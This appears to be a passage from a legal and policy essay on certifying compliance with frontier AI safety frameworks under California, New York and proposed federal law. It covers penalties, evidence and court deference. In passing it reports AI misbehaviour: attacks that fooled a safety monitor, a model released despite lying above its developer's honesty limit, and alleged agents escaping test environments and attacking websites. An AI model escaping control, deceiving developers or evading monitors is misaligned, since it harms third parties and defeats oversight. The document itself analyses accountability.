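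The meanings of "halt" and "specified" mattered in Astra's case. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical and confirmed this on 1 September. In between, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August but continued some smaller-scale training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the controls that such work now needed. They included stronger isolation from the internet and a monitoring system that alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false.

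Development clearly did not stop completely. OpenAI could answer that the halt applied only once it had confirmed the Critical rating, or that it had specified the standard by describing the new controls. The second answer would be weaker for any work between 7 and 18 August, unless OpenAI had written the controls down internally by then. Any conclusion about whether OpenAI had specified the standard is an inference, because the clause leaves open who must specify it, where, and in how much detail.

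Also on 18 August, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. Suppose a later version defines the Critical standard as exactly what the company did that month. The definition might be good, and it would apply to later models, but it could not settle whether OpenAI complied in August. An officer would need to find the standard staff were using at the time.

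### When a safeguard is replaced by an equivalent

A developer may replace a required safeguard with another and claim the new one is just as good. The framework sometimes permits this. OpenAI describes its published list of possible safeguards as illustrative and not a definitive checklist, so choosing different ones is not necessarily a departure. But its framework requires staff to identify, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it has to reach.

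An officer can reasonably check a claim of equivalence by asking whether the replacement addresses the same threat and meets the same threshold, on the same kind of test, before the release.

The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the kind of test matters. It caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous answers on a set of difficult examples labelled by experts. Suppose OpenAI had replaced it with a monitor that caught 92% on ordinary traffic. The replacement could easily be worse against a determined attacker despite its higher score, because the difficult set included attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the original monitor.

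The timing of a safeguard also matters. A filter that blocks an answer and a system that bans the user the next day might catch the same share of dangerous requests, but the ban comes after the user has the answer. OpenAI conceded that its after-the-fact monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report would require.

Anthropic's replacement evaluations in 2024 are easier to accept, since the company said they gave a more accurate assessment than the placeholders. Outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic's account for this, but an officer could check it by asking for the results of both sets of tests on the same model, or for a note written before the change that explained the reasons for it.

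If a framework names a specific safeguard and the developer uses something else, the substitution is a departure even if the replacement works. Evidence that the replacement is equivalent can make the departure immaterial. The officer should still record it, because after three such substitutions the framework may no longer describe what the company does.

### Does a certificate reward vague promises?

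A developer whose framework makes few commitments has few ways to depart from it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because OpenAI had made a fairly definite promise about misalignment and had been open about what it had not done. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding* supports holding OpenAI to account, but objects that enforcement would punish the company for having good commitments and for being honest about missing them.

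Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contains detailed commitments, but it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for Californian law. According to Gallagher, that framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it, but would learn very little from the audit.

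xAI provides an example of a definite promise. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, according to Gallagher. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and it argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. On Gallagher's figures, it is firm that the score was far above the limit. It is an inference that the departure was material, though a strong one, because the limit directly controlled whether xAI could release a model. Outsiders could see the problem at once because xAI had written down a number. If it had promised only to release models that were "appropriately honest", there would have been no departure to point to.

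If an officer can't excuse a departure by reading a vague clause generously, the word "materially" lets them call it immaterial instead. If the company decides both which mitigations are "appropriate" and which failures matter, its officer could probably certify any release.

One reply is that the law can set minimum contents for frameworks. California has not settled how demanding these should be, and Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it begins to implement SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. Minimum contents would help only if they had to include definite triggers, because a developer can "address" any topic without committing to anything.

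Legislators could choose the wrong thresholds, or good ones could soon be out of date. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, and suggests a body of experts supervised by a regulator, like the one that writes American accounting rules. The FRONTIER Act instead has licensed organisations assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. King points out that the assessment applies only to developers that pass both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so a company could spend well over $10 billion on research without facing it if its revenue were still low.

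Published reasons for changes are a weaker check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Outsiders could read about the decision and criticise it, but they could not reverse it. The explanations were still useful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account suggests that a strict commitment can put pressure on test results, so an officer should look most closely at any finding that let the company avoid a burdensome commitment.

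The best argument for keeping "materially" is that companies might make their commitments vaguer without it. One of the two lessons Anthropic drew after the 2024 review was that its policy needed more flexibility, even though the lapses it reported were minor and it had faced no legal penalty. If a three-day delay had also prevented an officer from certifying a release, the company would have been under much more pressure to replace "every three months" with "regularly". Tolerating trivial lapses lets a developer keep a precise deadline without risking a launch over it. This argument is a prediction, since no company has yet had to sign such a certificate.

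A law could require developers to list the obligations for which any unrepaired failure is material, such as testing for biological weapons assistance and keeping the required misuse safeguards running. The officer would certify full compliance with those obligations and material compliance with the rest, and would attach the log of exceptions so that a regulator could dispute which exceptions were trivial. A developer might try to keep the list short, so the law would have to name some of the obligations.

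## Who would judge a certificate, and what would follow from a false one?

Under SB 53, California's attorney general would first decide whether a developer's exceptions were trivial, and a court would make the final decision. Private parties cannot sue a developer for noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), though employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a risk. A customer who bought a model because of a false certificate would have to rely on a different law.

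Some state offices read developers' reports but do not bring cases. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and large developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's new office inside the Department of Financial Services will have a similar role. In both New York and Illinois, the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the first outsider to judge compliance would be an auditor hired by the developer. The developer would then send a redacted audit report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted to receive reports. Under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary would also get an unredacted copy but could not sue over a false transparency report or a violation of the developer's framework. The US Attorney General could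 sue, but would start with the redacted version.

A state attorney general who had opted in could sue too, normally after notifying the federal government. But the state could not sue a developer over a violation already covered by a federal case, and a later federal case would pause the state's case. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end a stronger state case.

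### The penalties

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, so the attorney general could hardly seek a large penalty for a trivial one. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The FRONTIER Act would also set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but it would count each day that a violation continued as a separate violation. If a developer published a knowingly false transparency report and corrected it after 90 days, the government could ask for up to $90 million. The developer would reply that it made the statement only once, on the day of publication, and the bill does not resolve the question. A missing safeguard is more clearly a continuing violation.

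For a very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion over three years, $1 million is less than 0.02% of that revenue and $90 million is less than 1.8%. The bill would also let the government seek an injunction, which could cost a developer more than the fine if it kept a model off the market until staff ran a missing test.

All these penalties fall on the developer. An officer who signed a false certificate would be personally liable for them only if the law creating the certificate provided for it. Sending the certificate to a federal agency would be riskier for the signer, because a general statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

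### How a dispute would run

The attorney general would first have to find out about the lapse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would list material deviations once a year, so a lapse just after one audit could stay hidden until the next unless a whistleblower came forward sooner.

Incident reports are another source of information. The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

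The bill also defines these incidents more broadly, counting any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California counts it only if it results in death or injury. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the bill would require the developer to report it. California would require a report only if the escape fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

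The attorney general can also demand documents. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026, in an inquiry that began with the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the state received only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

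A certificate could make this stage easier if the law also required the developer to keep the evidence behind it, as New York requires of banks. The state could then ask for one identifiable file, and a file with little evidence would itself be a problem for the signer. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it had a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

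If the developer's lawyers decided which exceptions were material, it might still withhold some records by claiming that their advice was privileged. A law could reduce this problem by requiring staff to keep the log of exceptions as an ordinary business record, separate from any legal advice.

At trial, the government would normally have to show that its version of the facts was more likely true than not. In a California case about a false certificate, it would have to prove that the statement was false or misleading in a material way. The developer would probably have to prove that it spoke reasonably and in good faith, because courts usually place that burden on whoever claims an exception.

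The state could avoid much of this by suing over the failure to follow the framework instead. It would then have to prove only that the developer had not complied, and the seriousness of the lapse would affect the size of the penalty. An attorney general with strong evidence of a skipped test but weak evidence about what the signer knew would probably prefer this route.

Both sides would want expert witnesses. A biologist could explain what a skipped test measures and how similar models usually score. A safety researcher could say whether another safeguard would have stopped the same harm. Neither could usually testify that the omission was "material" in the legal sense, because the court must decide that.

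Experts would find it harder to quantify the risk. One might say that skipping the test created a 10% chance of releasing a model without safeguards it needed, and another might say 0.5%. Federal judges admit expert opinion only if it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. California judges can exclude speculation, and New York courts ask whether experts in the field generally accept the method. A judge might reject both figures but let an expert rerun the test on the stored checkpoint. The result would show whether the worry was realistic, but it would not settle what the company should have thought on the day it signed.

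In a federal case, jurors could weigh this evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that a defendant facing civil penalties can have a jury decide liability, while the judge sets the amount. Jurors might find a dispute about virology hard to follow, and they could easily give more weight to an email in which the biology lead called the missing test essential than to either expert.

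### How much weight would a regulator's definition carry?

A regulator could publish its own view of what "materially" means. For federal law, the main authority on how far a court would follow that view is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still consider an agency's view, especially if it is well reasoned and consistent, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has given the agency.

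Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would mostly check that the Under Secretary's criteria for a "material modification" were reasonable and within the power Congress had granted. If the Under Secretary also defined "material deviations", which the bill does not require, a court could adopt that definition if it found it persuasive, but would not have to.

The Under Secretary might be able to avoid this problem by regulation. The bill requires regulations on the minimum contents of frameworks, including the internal governance that ensures developers implement them. A regulation could make each framework list the departures that the developer will treat as material. The developer would then have to follow the list as part of its framework, and a court would have less need to define "material". A developer could object that such a list goes beyond minimum contents, but the argument for the regulation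 seems reasonable.

California courts make a similar distinction under *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). When an agency makes a rule under power the legislature gave it, a court mainly asks whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary. When an agency only interprets a statute, the weight a court gives its view depends on factors such as the agency's expertise and how careful and consistent its interpretation has been. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue but gives the office no general power to make rules about compliance, so a court would treat its reading of "materially false or misleading" as an interpretation. That reading would carry less weight if it first appeared in a lawsuit than if the office had published it beforehand.

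New York courts defer to an agency where a statute's application depends on technical knowledge, but they decide pure questions of statutory meaning themselves. They also tend to accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulations. The Department of Financial Services would therefore have more influence over how courts read "materially complied" in the cybersecurity rules it wrote than over how they read "materially" in the RAISE Act. It could still help a court decide whether a skipped evaluation made a safeguard unreliable, which is partly a technical question.

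### Quicker ways to settle the meaning

A trial and its appeals could take years, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. Regulations could come sooner, because the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set the minimum contents of frameworks, after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a framework or hire an auditor, so the regulations could be in place before the first audit if the Under Secretary met the deadline.

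Guidance is faster still, but it isn't binding. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) notes that the office issued two legal advisories in 2025 on how existing law applies to AI. A similar advisory could list ten examples of lapses and identify which ones the office would regard as material. Companies would probably follow it, because a developer that ignored a published example would find it hard to argue later that it had acted reasonably.

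The first settlement might have the most influence, because every other developer's lawyers would read it. New York's cybersecurity orders are an example, but they offer limited guidance because they describe serious lapses without defining "materially". A settlement also reflects bargaining, since a company might accept a doubtful interpretation to avoid a trial, and the state might drop a good claim to finish quickly. Other signers would learn much more from an agreed statement of which lapses were material, and why, than from the size of the payment.

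### Laws that are not about AI

A false certificate could also break older laws, each of which requires something besides the falsehood.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove besides a false or misleading statement | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | The Securities and Exchange Commission or investors | A link to buying or selling securities, importance to a reasonable investor, and intent or recklessness; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Damages, penalties, bans on serving as an officer |
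| Federal Trade Commission law on deception | The Commission | That it was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices | Usually an order; penalties for breaking the order |
| False Claims Act | The federal government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | A claim for government money, knowledge, and importance to the decision to pay | Triple the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
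| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, among others | That it was likely to deceive the public | Injunction, repayment, up to $2,500 per violation |

Securities law applies to share sales by private companies as well as listed ones. An investor would have to connect the certificate to a loss, for example by showing that the shares fell when the truth came out. That would be difficult if the shares did not trade publicly, but the Commission does not have to prove a loss.

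An officer might defend the certificate by saying that "materially complied" was only an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis, and gave the example of a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An officer who declared every exception immaterial without asking any of the scientists would be in a similar position to that company. *Omnicare* concerned the documents companies file when they offer shares, but courts have applied its reasoning to securities fraud more widely.

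The Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone. It would have more difficulty proving the effect on consumers, because a chatbot user may never have heard of the certificate. The Commission would have a better case if the developer had used the certificate in its advertising.

Without any new legislation, a Commission settlement with an AI developer could require a certificate very like the one a new AI law might require. Many of the Commission's data security settlements already make a senior manager certify every year that the company has put the order's requirements in place and has corrected or disclosed any material noncompliance the manager knows of.

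The False Claims Act would matter if a government agency bought the model. The materiality test from *Escobar* would apply, so it would help to show that the agency had refused to pay for other models with the same defect. The Act also encourages insiders to come forward by usually letting a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. A safety researcher whose finding was left out of the summary might sue this way. California and New York have their own false claims laws covering state money.

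### The record under SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for 11 months by the start of December 2026. The Midas Project made the first well-known accusation under it in February, in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and the dispute has produced no public ruling on what the framework required.

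The most important case so far relies on other laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His complaint is based on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance (harm to a community or a large number of people). It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while not following its own internal policies. OpenAI also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

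According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If so, the case is close to one about a false certificate, even though no officer signed anything, because the state would compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did.

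The choice of law may have a practical explanation. OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework, so breaching only the Preparedness Framework might not violate SB 53, but a claim about misleading the public can rest on either document. The Unfair Competition Law also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state could use it to sue over a breach of SB 53.

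The available remedies may have mattered too. The state is seeking an injunction, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 80 violations would come to $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total would be much larger if the court counted each misleading message to a user as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 for each deceptive communication about medical implants.

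OpenAI disputes the state's account. Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A problem shared by other labs would not excuse a false statement, but it could help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unusually careless.

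A group from 15 states, led by Iowa's attorney general, has also sought information from OpenAI about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several labs, but the official who confirmed this described an inquiry into dangers to consumers, not into whether the labs' statements about their safety practices were true.

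The lack of a ruling under SB 53 is weak evidence that developers have complied with it. The attorney general's office often keeps its investigations private, and it has been building its own AI expertise, as Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed how to sort incident reports among the choices California faces in implementing the law. An officer signing in December 2026 would therefore have to decide what was material without a court decision under SB 53 to follow, and would be wise to record the reasons.
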